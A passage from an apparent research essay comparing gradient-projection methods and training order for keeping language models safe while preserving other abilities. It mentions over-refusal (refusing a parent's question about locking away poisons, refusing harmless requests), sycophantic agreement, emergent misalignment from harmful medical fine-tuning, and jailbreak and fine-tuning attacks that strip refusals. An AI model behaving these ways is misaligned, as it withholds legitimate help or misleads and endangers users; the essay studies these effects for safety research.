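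Counting directions understates how restrictive the rule is. A single protected gradient blocks all progress if it points exactly opposite to the new objective's gradient, as in the two bowls. The count is also first-order, so it leaves out the limits that curvature imposes near a minimum. For example, if a loss averages the squared errors on 10,000 examples, holding it steady far from the minimum is a single constraint, because some errors can grow while others shrink. At zero loss, every error is zero, so holding the loss there means preserving all 10,000 answers.

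Blocking the same directions throughout training doesn't give lasting protection, because gradients change as the model's parameters change. Sun and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which initially scored 3.33% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Safety training without protection reduced the score to 1.57%. With protection, the final score was 3.35% when they recalculated the blocked directions every five steps, but 1.50% when they never did. Keeping the directions fixed seems to have given this ability no protection by the end of training.

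The developer also chooses the protected set, so premise 2 is easy to avoid in principle. In practice, the set may keep growing. If a company tests each new version against the test suites of all earlier releases, every release adds constraints, so a safety objective added late is subject to more of them than one added early.

### Protecting a loss and protecting a behaviour

The no-harm rule protects only what someone has chosen to measure, so it entrenches a behaviour only if changing that behaviour would raise a protected loss. In the example where the old loss was ½(x + y)², training moved x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to −1. If x and y were two behaviours of the model, both would have changed, but the protected loss would have ended where it began because it depends only on their sum.

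Sun and colleagues' experiments show the same distinction in a language model. They repeated the safety training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different protected losses and compared results on SimpleQA and HHH, a test of whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless.

| Protected losses | SimpleQA | HHH |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.33% | 88.77% |
| None | 1.57% | 87.52% |
| Helpfulness only | 1.94% | 88.74% |
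| Truthfulness only | 3.17% | 87.54% |
| Both | 3.35% | 90.68% |

Protecting helpfulness preserved the HHH score but restored little of the factual accuracy, and protecting truthfulness did the reverse. The differences in HHH are small, but the pattern on SimpleQA is clearer. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers need to choose reference data that matches the abilities they want to keep. They also caution that their guarantee is local and covers only the chosen losses, so it doesn't extend to every ability a user might care about.

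The rule doesn't protect a helpful model's willingness to assist with crimes merely because the model acquired it early, which weakens the entrenchment argument somewhat. If the helpfulness loss uses only ordinary requests, a model can learn to refuse harmful ones without raising that loss, as long as it can tell the two apart. The rule would still reject updates that also raise the loss on ordinary requests.

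A loss can depend on behaviour nobody meant to protect. For example, if users' ratings favour flattering answers, protecting a helpfulness loss based on those ratings would stop a later honesty objective from reducing the flattery. To predict what the rule will entrench, a developer has to know what each protected loss rewards, which may not be clear from its name.

### Safety can come first

The entrenchment argument applies to any objective added late, whether or not it concerns safety. If the developer trains refusals first and protects them, helpfulness can then improve only through updates that don't make refusals worse.

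*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses one-sided projection in this way to protect safety when a user fine-tunes a safety-trained model on their own task. After the projection, the method adds a multiple of the safety gradient to each update to keep improving safety. The user's task is not protected, because the added gradient may conflict with it.

Protecting safety first also entrenches mistakes in the safety objective. Suppose the refusal data labels every question about poisons as harmful, including a parent's question about which household products to lock away. A model trained on this data learns to refuse the parent. If a helpfulness objective added later rewards answering the question while the refusal data remains protected, the rule blocks the correction, just as it would have blocked a safety objective added late.

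Developers can't always train for safety first, since a model has to understand requests before it can learn which ones to refuse. But they can start training on refusals before they finish training for helpfulness. In the two-bowl example, a model that starts at (0, 1) and trains on both objectives together with MGDA or PCGrad ends at (0, 0), where both losses are 1, without raising either loss along the way. Minimizing an equally weighted sum of the losses leads to the same point.

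## Experiments that protect one objective while training another

In some experiments with one-sided protection, researchers add safety training to a chat model while protecting its existing abilities, as in the entrenchment argument. In others, they protect the model's safety while training it on a user's task. All of these experiments restrict the direction of each update, but none measures the protected losses after a step and undoes the step if one has risen, so they don't test the finite-step rule.

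### Adding safety while protecting capabilities

Sun and colleagues call their method OGPSA, short for orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment. They started from two released chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The safety data was 10,000 examples from a public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini as the correct answers. Only 400 further examples stood for the abilities they wanted to keep, 200 for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness. The method repeats three steps:

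1. Every K updates, compute one gradient on a small batch of helpfulness examples and another on a batch of truthfulness examples.
2. Turn these into two perpendicular directions of length one.
3. At every update until the next refresh, remove from the safety gradient everything that lies along either direction.

The third step is stricter than the no-harm rule because it removes the overlap even when following it would have improved helpfulness.

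Sun and colleagues used two kinds of safety training, both separately and one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate refusals. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers and learns to prefer a refusal to an unsafe reply. The protected directions change every K updates, with K set to 30 for supervised training and 5 for DPO. With batches of 128 examples, the supervised stage lasts about 234 updates and the DPO stage about 78, so the directions change roughly eight times in the supervised stage and 16 times in the DPO stage.

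The experiments compared OGPSA with unprotected safety training and with three common ways to limit the damage. One averages the model's parameters from before and after safety training. Another, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The third mixes 10,000 general examples into the safety data, which amounts to training on a weighted sum. The table gives some of the results for Llama after supervised training followed by DPO.

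| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WildChat | StrongReject | XSTest | Stereotype | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 15.8 | 56.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Unprotected | 59.4 | 99.9 | 87.0 | 72.6 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| Mixed with general data | 17.6 | 75.7 | 89.0 | 94.4 | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| OGPSA | 45.8 | 94.5 | 91.5 | 88.1 | 57.7 | 3.3 |

The first four columns measure safety, and higher is better in every column. WildChat counts refusals of toxic messages from real conversations. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests reworded with two jailbreak techniques to get around refusals. XSTest here counts refusals of openly harmful requests, and Stereotype counts refusals of prompts about stereotypes. IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions.

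#### Results for and against entrenchment

The WildChat and StrongReject results fit the entrenchment argument. When training protected two earlier objectives, the model scored 13.6 points worse on one test and 5.4 points worse on the other. It kept more of its ability to follow instructions, but the projection recovered only about 60% of what unprotected training had destroyed.

The other two safety scores show the opposite effect. Unprotected training made Llama worse at refusing prompts about stereotypes, and the projection prevented most of that decline. As a result, the average of the four safety scores is nearly the same with the projection (80.0) as without it (79.7). Across both models and all three training schedules, OGPSA lowered the WildChat score in five of six cases and the StrongReject score in four. It raised the XSTest score in five cases and never lowered the Stereotype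 score.

The results for Qwen with DPO alone are harder to reconcile with entrenchment. The projection raised StrongReject from 63.6 to 72.6, and the other three safety scores also rose. StrongReject was higher when the protected directions were refreshed more often, at 65.0 with a refresh every ten updates, 72.6 with one every five, and 80.6 with one every two, even though more frequent refreshes should tighten the protection and leave less room for safety. An automated search for strings of text that defeat refusals succeeded against 24% of requests after DPO with OGPSA, compared with 54% after DPO without it.

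The projection's effect may depend more on the type of training than on the number of spare directions. Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the projection lowered StrongReject after supervised training and raised it after DPO. The drop after supervised training grew from 1.2 points in the smallest model to 3.1 in the largest, although a larger model should have more spare directions. These differences are small and have no error bars, so they don't show that size makes entrenchment worse.

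The argument's conclusion is about a weighted sum, so unprotected training is also the wrong comparison. The mixed-data runs are closer. At the one weighting tested, OGPSA produced the safer model, beating those runs on both WildChat and StrongReject in all six cases, by 17 to 33 points. A mixture with less general data might have matched or beaten OGPSA, but Sun and colleagues didn't vary the proportion.

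OGPSA's advantage in average gain comes mostly from one test, SimpleQA. With supervised training followed by DPO, the average gain over the starting model was 33.0% with OGPSA and 19.7% without it on Llama, and 42.7% and 34.0% on Qwen. This figure works out as the mean percentage change over ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. Llama answered only 1.9% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly before this training, and afterward it answered 3.3% with OGPSA and 0.3% without it. That gap accounts for more than the whole difference between Llama's two averages. Over the other nine tests, its average gain is 28.6% with OGPSA and 31.4% without it. On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of the difference. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests.

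#### Why two directions are a weak test

If the safety gradient of a model with seven billion parameters pointed in a random direction, two protected directions would contain less than a billionth of its squared length on average. Real gradients overlap more with the protected directions, but protecting two directions can still leave most of the update unchanged.

OGPSA also protects helpfulness only from its current level. It measures the two reference gradients at the model's current parameters, so if curvature or batch noise has already raised the helpfulness loss, the method protects only against a further rise. The entrenchment argument depends on the earlier losses being near their minimums and on the rule keeping them there. A model trained with OGPSA can lose a little helpfulness between refreshes, so it is less constrained than the argument requires.

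The projection may not work by protecting the abilities it targets. In one run, Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems and repeated the supervised training on Qwen. SimpleQA accuracy was 3.44%, compared with 0.79% without protection and 3.70% when they protected truthfulness alone. WildChat and StrongReject scores also rose slightly. Perhaps gradients from many kinds of ordinary text share a direction, and removing it prevents some general damage. In that case, two directions could protect many abilities, with little conflict between any of them and safety.

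The added computation discourages researchers from protecting more objectives, because each one needs its own gradient at every refresh. Protecting two objectives with OGPSA lengthened supervised training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over four hours. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* that training with projection at every step often takes two to three times as much computation as ordinary training. They instead use a small model to pick training examples whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to those of general knowledge, which avoids projection during the main run.

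### Blocking whole subspaces

The method in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, called NSPO, restricts safety training much more heavily. As the last section described, it keeps the outputs of the model's weight matrices on general text unchanged. If the columns of K are the inputs that a weight matrix W receives when the original model reads that text, an update Δ to W must satisfy

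ΔK = 0

The updates that meet this condition form the null space in the method's name.

The reference text uses some input directions heavily and others hardly at all. NSPO measures this use by the eigenvalues of KKᵀ and blocks every direction whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.0005. Blocking one input direction removes one degree of freedom from each row of W, so in a matrix with 4,000 rows it removes 4,000 directions in parameter space, compared with OGPSA's two for the entire model. If every layer keeps producing the same outputs on the reference text, each later layer keeps receiving the same inputs, so the blocked directions remain valid as training proceeds.

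The experiments used 1,000 general examples covering common sense, mathematics and code to decide what to block. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 11,000 safety prompts, using an automatic classifier to reward safe answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, was 81.7% before training and 82.0% after. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had similar safety gains, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

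These results count against premise 3 of the entrenchment argument, that every change that improves safety must harm an earlier objective. Safety improved a great deal even though the method blocked every direction that the reference examples used strongly. However, those examples were ordinary questions, and most of the safety tests used plainly harmful ones, so a model can tell them apart fairly easily. The borderline chemistry question from the last section would be a harder case.

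The same experiments also provide evidence for entrenchment. When the number of general examples increased from 500 to 2,000, which shrinks the null space, the model kept more of its general abilities but became less safe. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold, which blocks more directions, had the same effect. The argument implies this pattern, and no other experiment of this kind shows it so directly. W-DOOR, a rival method that balances safety and general ability in a single objective, reduced successful requests on SORRY-Bench to 15.0% on Qwen, further than NSPO did. But accuracy on GSM8K fell to 57.9%, a loss few developers would accept.

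The paper also compared the projection with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much the trained model's answer probabilities differ from the original's. Adding this penalty to the safety objective gives a weighted sum of the two. Training with neither the penalty nor the projection made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but made the models considerably less safe, while the projection did well on both. As with OGPSA, the comparison used one weight rather than the best one.

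*DNAlign* (2026) later applied the same idea outside training. It applies a null-space projection to control signals it adds to the model's internal state, so that they act on harmful content without affecting neutral knowledge. Because the projection limits those signals and not weight updates, it has no direct bearing on entrenchment.

### Protecting safety while training a new task

When a company lets customers fine-tune its model, the model is trained for safety first and for the customer's task later. A few harmful examples in the customer's data can undo the model's refusals.

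#### SafeGrad

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the method from the last section, one-sided projection with an added safety gradient. In their main experiment, they trained Gemma-3-4B-IT to classify the sentiment of short texts using 1,000 examples, some of which they replaced with harmful requests and compliant answers. They computed the protected gradient from a separate set of 100 safety examples. The harmful score below is the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that an automatic classifier labeled unsafe.

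| Harmful share of the user's data | Harmful score, plain training | Harmful score, safety examples mixed in | Harmful score, SafeGrad | Task accuracy, plain training | Task accuracy, SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 | 94.0 | 93.9 |

SafeGrad cut the harmful score from 49.4 to 4.0 and lowered task accuracy by 0.6 points, averaged over five proportions of harmful data. On GSM8K, the protected model's accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for the unprotected one. Llama and Qwen models gave similar results on the sentiment task.

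Gradient measurements help explain why the task lost so little. With clean data, the cosine of the angle φ between the task and safety gradients was 0.02, so there was almost no conflict to remove. The cosine fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. Even at −0.16, projection reduces first-order progress on the user's loss by only about 2.6%, because a projected gradient keeps 1 − cos²φ of that progress. Small corrections in a consistent direction can still add up over a run's 1,000 updates.

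The accuracy figures don't measure everything the rule blocked. The user's training loss rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests as well as for labeling sentiment correctly. The protected model learned to label sentiment but not to comply, so here entrenchment had the effect the developer wants.

But part of SafeGrad's benefit comes from its safety loss. This loss uses a KL divergence to train the model to match the original model's full range of answer probabilities on the safety examples, which gives far more information than a list of correct refusals. When 20% of the data was harmful, the harmful score was 54.1 with plain training, 11.7 with the projection and an ordinary refusal loss, and 4.4 with the projection and the KL loss. With only ten safety examples, SafeGrad scored 31.5 with the refusal loss and 4.6 with the KL loss. The main comparisons don't include the KL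 loss without the projection, so they can't separate the two contributions.

Null-space methods also exist for protecting safety during fine-tuning. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) limits fine-tuning updates so that the model's internal activations on harmful prompts stay the same, and it starts training in directions that matter little for safety.

#### NeuronGuard

*NeuronGuard* combines a projection with a different kind of safety training. It finds the neurons that best distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, switches off the top 5% in each layer, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. Refusals then depend on more of the network, which makes them harder for an attacker to remove.

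When the safety and task gradients conflict, the method picks one at random, projects it against the other, and adds the result to the other gradient. This treats the objectives equally but doesn't protect either one at every step. With the earlier gradients, (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−3, 1) for refusal, projecting the helpfulness gradient gives an update of (−2.9, 1.3), which makes helpfulness worse. Projecting the refusal gradient gives (1, 1), as one-sided projection did earlier, and makes refusals worse.

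The experiments involved fine-tuning three models on four tasks, with ten random seeds each. On the sentiment task, disabling safety neurons in an undefended Llama model made it comply with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the defended model. The defense lowered performance on the new task by one to seven percentage points. Llama's accuracy on sentiment fell from 93% to 92%, and Qwen's on GSM8K fell from 65% to 58%. These losses reflect the whole method, including the extra safety training, not just the projection.

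On the Llama sentiment task, adding the two gradients without projection gave 59% accuracy, barely better than guessing between two labels. The full method, which projects one gradient chosen at random, reached 92%. Projecting both gradients against each other, as PCGrad does, gave only 66%, and the model was also easier to attack. This is surprising, because projecting both harms neither loss to first order, while projecting one at random can harm either. The paper's reason for projecting only one gradient is that projecting both shrinks the update unnecessarily. That could explain such a large gap only if the conflicts were severe, and the experiment doesn't test whether a larger step size would have closed it.

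#### Selective generalization

The new task in the SafeGrad and NeuronGuard experiments was itself harmless. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues instead chose training tasks that tend to spread bad behaviour to other situations. They compared seven methods, including one that makes the task gradient perpendicular to a gradient computed on examples of good behaviour.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave on one subject also misbehaves on others. The aim was to confine the bad advice to medical questions, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers on other subjects. Simply mixing these examples into the training data didn't help. Giving them more weight improved the model's general behavior but made it worse at the medical task.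 Every method faced some version of this trade-off. A KL penalty and DPO gave the best compromises, ahead of gradient projection.

In the second experiment, Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors by training on conversations in which the user was always right. Its mathematics improved, but it also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong. The protective examples showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and honest disagreement, but the 95% confidence intervals over six training runs were wide, so the advantage may not be real.

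Protection also depended on how close the protective examples were to the behaviour at risk. Only examples about greatest common divisors kept the model from agreeing with wrong answers to greatest-common-divisor problems. In a simpler test, Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma to name a colour for each combination of a point and a word, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding examples for one word from another category usually repaired the answers for that word and few others. They mixed these examples into the training data, but a projection based on the same examples would have a similar problem, because it can protect only what the gradient of those examples measures.

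### Comparing the two directions

When safety was the late objective, it lost up to 13.6 points on a single test, compared with up to seven points for a user's task in the SafeGrad and NeuronGuard experiments. In both cases, the late objective sometimes did better with the protection than without it. The larger loss doesn't mean that safety suffers more from being trained late, because classifying text has little to do with refusing harmful requests, and SafeGrad's gradients barely conflicted on clean data. The trade-off was much harder to avoid when the new task was itself objectionable, as with the medical advice.

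The experiments also did more to protect safety than to protect capabilities. SafeGrad and NeuronGuard keep training on safety throughout, so they can repair damage that the projection doesn't prevent. OGPSA only removes parts of the safety update and never trains on the helpfulness or truthfulness examples. A developer who applied SafeGrad's recipe in reverse, with helpfulness as the protected objective, might preserve more helpfulness than OGPSA did, though this might weaken refusals more.

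SafeGrad's protected examples covered the tested behaviour unusually well because its harmful training data, safety examples and test prompts all derive from the same dataset, BeaverTails. Sun and colleagues relied on 400 examples to represent six quite different tests of general ability. Refusals of familiar requests are easier to protect than everything that makes an assistant useful, and the results of Azarbal and colleagues suggest that safety would also be hard to protect against unfamiliar threats.

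### What the studies did not vary

All of these experiments began with a released chat model that had already learned both to help and to refuse. Llama refused 88.5% of the openly harmful requests in XSTest before Sun and colleagues trained it, so they were giving it a second round of safety training rather than introducing safety late. The studies used several models, but Llama and Qwen differ in size, data and design as well as in how they balance the objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. Repeating a run with new random seeds doesn't isolate it either, because every run starts from the same released model.

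None of the studies trained the same objectives in both orders. A test of order would train a model on safety and then capabilities under a given rule, then repeat the run from the same starting model, with the same data, in the reverse order. Comparing OGPSA with SafeGrad can't replace this experiment because they use different losses and projections.

The protected set was small in every experiment. Sun and colleagues compared protecting one direction with protecting two, and the NSPO experiments varied the amount and type of general text. Neither set of experiments protected everything a company would test before a release.

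The runs also had a fixed length, whereas the entrenchment argument is about the point where no permitted improvement remains. OGPSA's DPO stage ended after about 78 updates, and a safety score at that point could reflect slow progress as easily as a lack of permitted improvements. NSPO's training did level off after 40% of the available safety data. By then the model was giving few harmful answers on most tests, so it may have stopped improving because the classifier had little left to flag.

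## How lasting early training is when no such rule applies

A developer might train a model for helpfulness, then for refusals under the no-harm rule, and find that it still complies with 30% of harmful requests. The rule may have blocked the updates that would have stopped this, but early behaviour can also survive ordinary training. If the same model complies with 20% of harmful requests after the same refusal training without the rule, the rule accounts for only 10 of the 30 percentage points. Repeating both runs with the refusal training first would show whether the rule increases harmful compliance more when refusal training comes second.

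Recent experiments on language models give some idea of what to expect from the runs without the rule. These experiments change the order or timing of training but allow every update, even if it makes an objective worse.

### The last text before instruction tuning

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict ordinary text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by DPO, reinforcement learning or both. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested whether the end of pretraining still matters after post-training.

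Researchers made six copies of OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, as it stood after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a single kind of source: web pages, web pages chosen with a different filter, writing about norms and how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful scenarios and included unsafe draft answers with critiques or revisions of them.

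All six copies then went through the same post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples taught them to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers then rewarded helpfulness and did nothing to preserve refusals.

After supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests at almost the same rate, 89.5% for the web copy and 88.2% for the safety copy. DPO made both refuse less often, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0, averaged over three test sets and three random seeds. Testing the two models before DPO would have given a developer no reason to expect this difference.

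Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders, to test whether the safety text had to come last. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO.

| Test set | Web text only | Safety text only | Filtered web, then safety | Safety, then filtered web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
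| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 20.9 | 35.9 |

On average, the copy trained first on the safety text lost at least as many refusals as the copy never trained on it. Training on another 500 million tokens of web text had removed the benefit. The more recent text had the larger effect, whereas entrenchment would have favoured the earlier text.

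The content of the final text also mattered. Another copy that went straight to post-training, without any extra text, lost 37.8 points, so even web text gave some protection. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but had almost no overall effect compared with web text, so the safety copy probably had not simply memorized refusal phrases. The result for the synthetic educational text is harder to explain, because that text had no obvious connection to safety, yet after DPO the copy trained on it refused about as often as the safety copy, with no statistically significant difference.

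The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety copies to find greatest common divisors with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both copies learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. The DPO result also held for a different model, Pythia-1B, which lost 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text.

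In the one pair of runs that Lu and colleagues checked, the same DPO training changed both copies' parameters by about 0.17% but did different amounts of damage. A smaller change to the safety copy therefore doesn't explain the difference in that pair. We would expect such a difference if an update's effect depends on the parameters it starts from, as the commutator formula describes for single steps.

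#### When the effect fades

The protection shrinks when the final text is a smaller share of pretraining. At 49 billion tokens, 500 million more is about 1% of what the model has already trained on, and using safety text instead of web text preserved 9.1 points of refusal (on a slightly different set of prompts from the table's). At 504 billion tokens it preserved 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so the true effect could be zero. At four trillion tokens it preserved about 0.5 points, but by then both copies refused nearly every AdvBench request even after DPO, so there was little room for a difference on that test.

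Shortening the final text had a similar effect. At 49 billion tokens, 50 million tokens of safety text still gave clear protection, but five million gave almost none. If protection depends on safety text's share of pretraining, a developer would need about 40 billion tokens of it to match the 1% condition in a four-trillion-token run, though nobody has shown that this would work.

The safety copy also refused more harmless and borderline requests than the web copy did, and it scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. A classifier that rated the harmfulness of the two models' answers directly found at most a weak difference. The final text therefore seems to have preserved less an ability to recognize harm than a general tendency to refuse.

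### When safety material enters pretraining

If recent text matters most, developers might be able to leave safety material until the end of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested several starting times on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens of text.

Their safety material had three parts. Rewritten harmful web pages explained why the content was dangerous, invented conversations showed an assistant refusing harmful requests, and a marker inserted at random places in harmful passages labelled them as potentially unsafe. The models were trained on this material from the start of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until it was introduced, they were trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe.

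#### Two ways of choosing words

The best starting time depended on the finished model's sampling method. Top-k sampling picks each token at random from the k most likely ones, and here k was ten. With this method, the models that started at 20% or 60% generally gave the fewest harmful answers, both before and after instruction tuning. The model that never started was the least safe before instruction tuning, although its training text was the cleanest.

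SafeBeam, the alternative method, keeps ten partial answers and drops the half that are most likely, by the model's probabilities, to continue with the harm marker. With SafeBeam, the safest models were those trained on the safety material from the beginning.

This difference makes sense because SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the marker, and a model trained with the marker from the start has longer to learn which kinds of text it goes with. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations supports this explanation. It separated safe from harmful text most accurately in the models that started earliest, especially when their data included the marker. Top-k sampling doesn't use the marker to filter answers, so predicting it better gives no direct advantage.

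The reason a delay helps with top-k sampling is less clear. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn much about safety, and that starting safety training too soon may teach it only shallow rules of thumb. They offer this as a hypothesis for later work.

#### Why earlier isn't simply better

Even with SafeBeam, the earliest start wasn't always the best. When Sam and colleagues attacked the models with strings of text optimized to make them comply, those that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than those that started at once or never. With top-k sampling, the starting time made no noticeable difference to the attacks' success. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken refusals by accident, starting at once was again best with SafeBeam, while starting at around 20% was best with top-k sampling.

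The models also differed in how much safety material they were trained on. The mixture that included it supplied all 600 billion tokens when introduced at the start of training, 480 billion when introduced at 20%, and 240 billion when introduced at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety material didn't consistently make a model safer, and conclude that timing matters beyond the total amount. But this pattern could also arise if a moderate amount works best and timing has no effect. Training every model on the same amount of safety material, in a single block placed early, midway or late, would separate the two explanations.

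These findings are compatible with the order experiment on OLMo. Every model that trained on safety material continued to do so until the end of pretraining, so all of them had trained on some recently. Sam and colleagues varied how early the material began, while Lu and colleagues varied whether it came last. Together, the experiments suggest that safety material should still be present at the end of pretraining, but they don't establish when it should begin.

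### Changing the order of post-training stages

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, because the later stages need a model that can already produce usable answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends DPO next and reinforcement learning last. It argues that a model should learn safety behaviour before reinforcement learning starts rewarding task success, because training would otherwise remove a guardrail to raise the completion rate slightly. The OLMo results suggest that this order isn't enough by itself to preserve safety behaviour. Those models had already learned to refuse, but reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic still lowered refusal by up to 18 points.

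#### DPO and reinforcement learning

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared both orders of DPO and GRPO. They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on survey questions that divide two groups of people, such as Democrats and Republicans. In some runs, they used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO. In others, they used GRPO before DPO. They varied the share of training examples that favoured each group from 0% to 100%.

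The models tended to exaggerate any imbalance in their data. For example, if 70% of the examples favour one group's answers and the trained model favours them 85% of the time, the amplification is 15 points. On questions that the training data covered, amplification averaged 4.4 points when GRPO came last and 12.9 points when DPO came last.

Most of this gap may come from which method was used last, rather than from order itself. Only the final stage used unbalanced data, so swapping the stages also changed which method was trained on it. Without the middle stage, amplification averaged 8.9 points with GRPO and 16.5 with DPO, a gap almost as large. Order may still have some effect, because a balanced round of DPO before GRPO halved GRPO's amplification.

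Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that it then learns little from GRPO. GRPO relies on differences in reward between sampled answers, and their setup sampled eight per question. If a model picks the same answer 99% of the time, all eight samples will be that answer in about 92% of cases. They all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. An early preference can therefore survive without any rule protecting it, because the model rarely produces the alternative.

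In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how hard it is to remove a preference. They used supervised fine-tuning to make eleven versions of each model, with political preferences ranging from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic. They then varied the mixture of opinions in the final stage to see whether any mixture would make the model side equally with both parties. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could always do this, with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO often needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing side. The sequences that combined DPO and GRPO sometimes failed with every mixture, as the table shows.

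| Model | Failures out of 11, DPO then GRPO | Failures out of 11, GRPO then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 | 0 |

Training order had a very large effect on OLMo, little effect on Llama, and the opposite effect on Qwen. The models in these sequences had also trained on the original preference twice, once during supervised fine-tuning and again in the middle stage, so some of the persistence may come from repetition rather than the combination of methods.

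A preference could also have an effect after later training had reversed it. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that favoured Democratic answers after three stages of training and fine-tuned them further on Republican ones. Models that had favoured Democratic answers since the first stage switched on 28% of the questions they had previously answered that way, compared with 83% for models that had originally favoured Republican answers. As with the copies of OLMo, models that gave similar answers responded very differently to further training.

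#### Distillation and reinforcement learning

In other cases, a later stage almost completely cancels an earlier one. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model gives feedback on every token. The paper measures accuracy in mathematics and science, so its results are only indirect evidence about safety.

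Reinforcement learning brought a four-billion-parameter student to 38.5% accuracy, not far below its teacher's 42.1%. Distillation from that teacher then reduced the student's accuracy to 28.4%. A student trained with distillation alone reached 29.2%, so the earlier reinforcement learning had left no lasting benefit. The student's token probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's while its accuracy fell, so distillation was still achieving its own objective.

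Distillation was much more useful than supervised fine-tuning as a first stage before reinforcement learning. Both groups of students had similar accuracy when reinforcement learning started, but after 260 steps the distilled students reached 38.5% to 43.1%, while the fine-tuned students reached 33.4% to 36.8%. The early stage mattered here mainly because it changed how much the model could learn later.

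The preparatory and final stages used different sets of mathematics problems, so this isn't an exact reversal of the two stages. But the two orders differ by at least ten points, and the change of problems seems unlikely to explain all of a gap that large.

#### Helpfulness and safety in either order

There is also a case in which order should make no difference at all. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, introduced SACPO, which trains a model for helpfulness and then for safety, or the other way round. In each stage, a penalty on KL divergence discourages the model from moving far from where that stage began. They show that the ideal final model gives each answer a probability proportional to

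p_0 × exp(r/β) × exp(λg/β)

Here p_0 is the answer's probability before either stage, r is its helpfulness, and g is its safety. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is the weight on safety. Helpfulness training contributes one factor and safety training the other, so the product is the same whichever stage comes first.

Suppose a model responds to a borderline chemistry question with a full answer 50% of the time, a partial answer 30% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time. Helpfulness training multiplies these probabilities by 4, 2 and 1, and safety training multiplies them by ¼, 1 and 2. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the final probabilities are about 33%, 40% and 27%, whichever training comes first.

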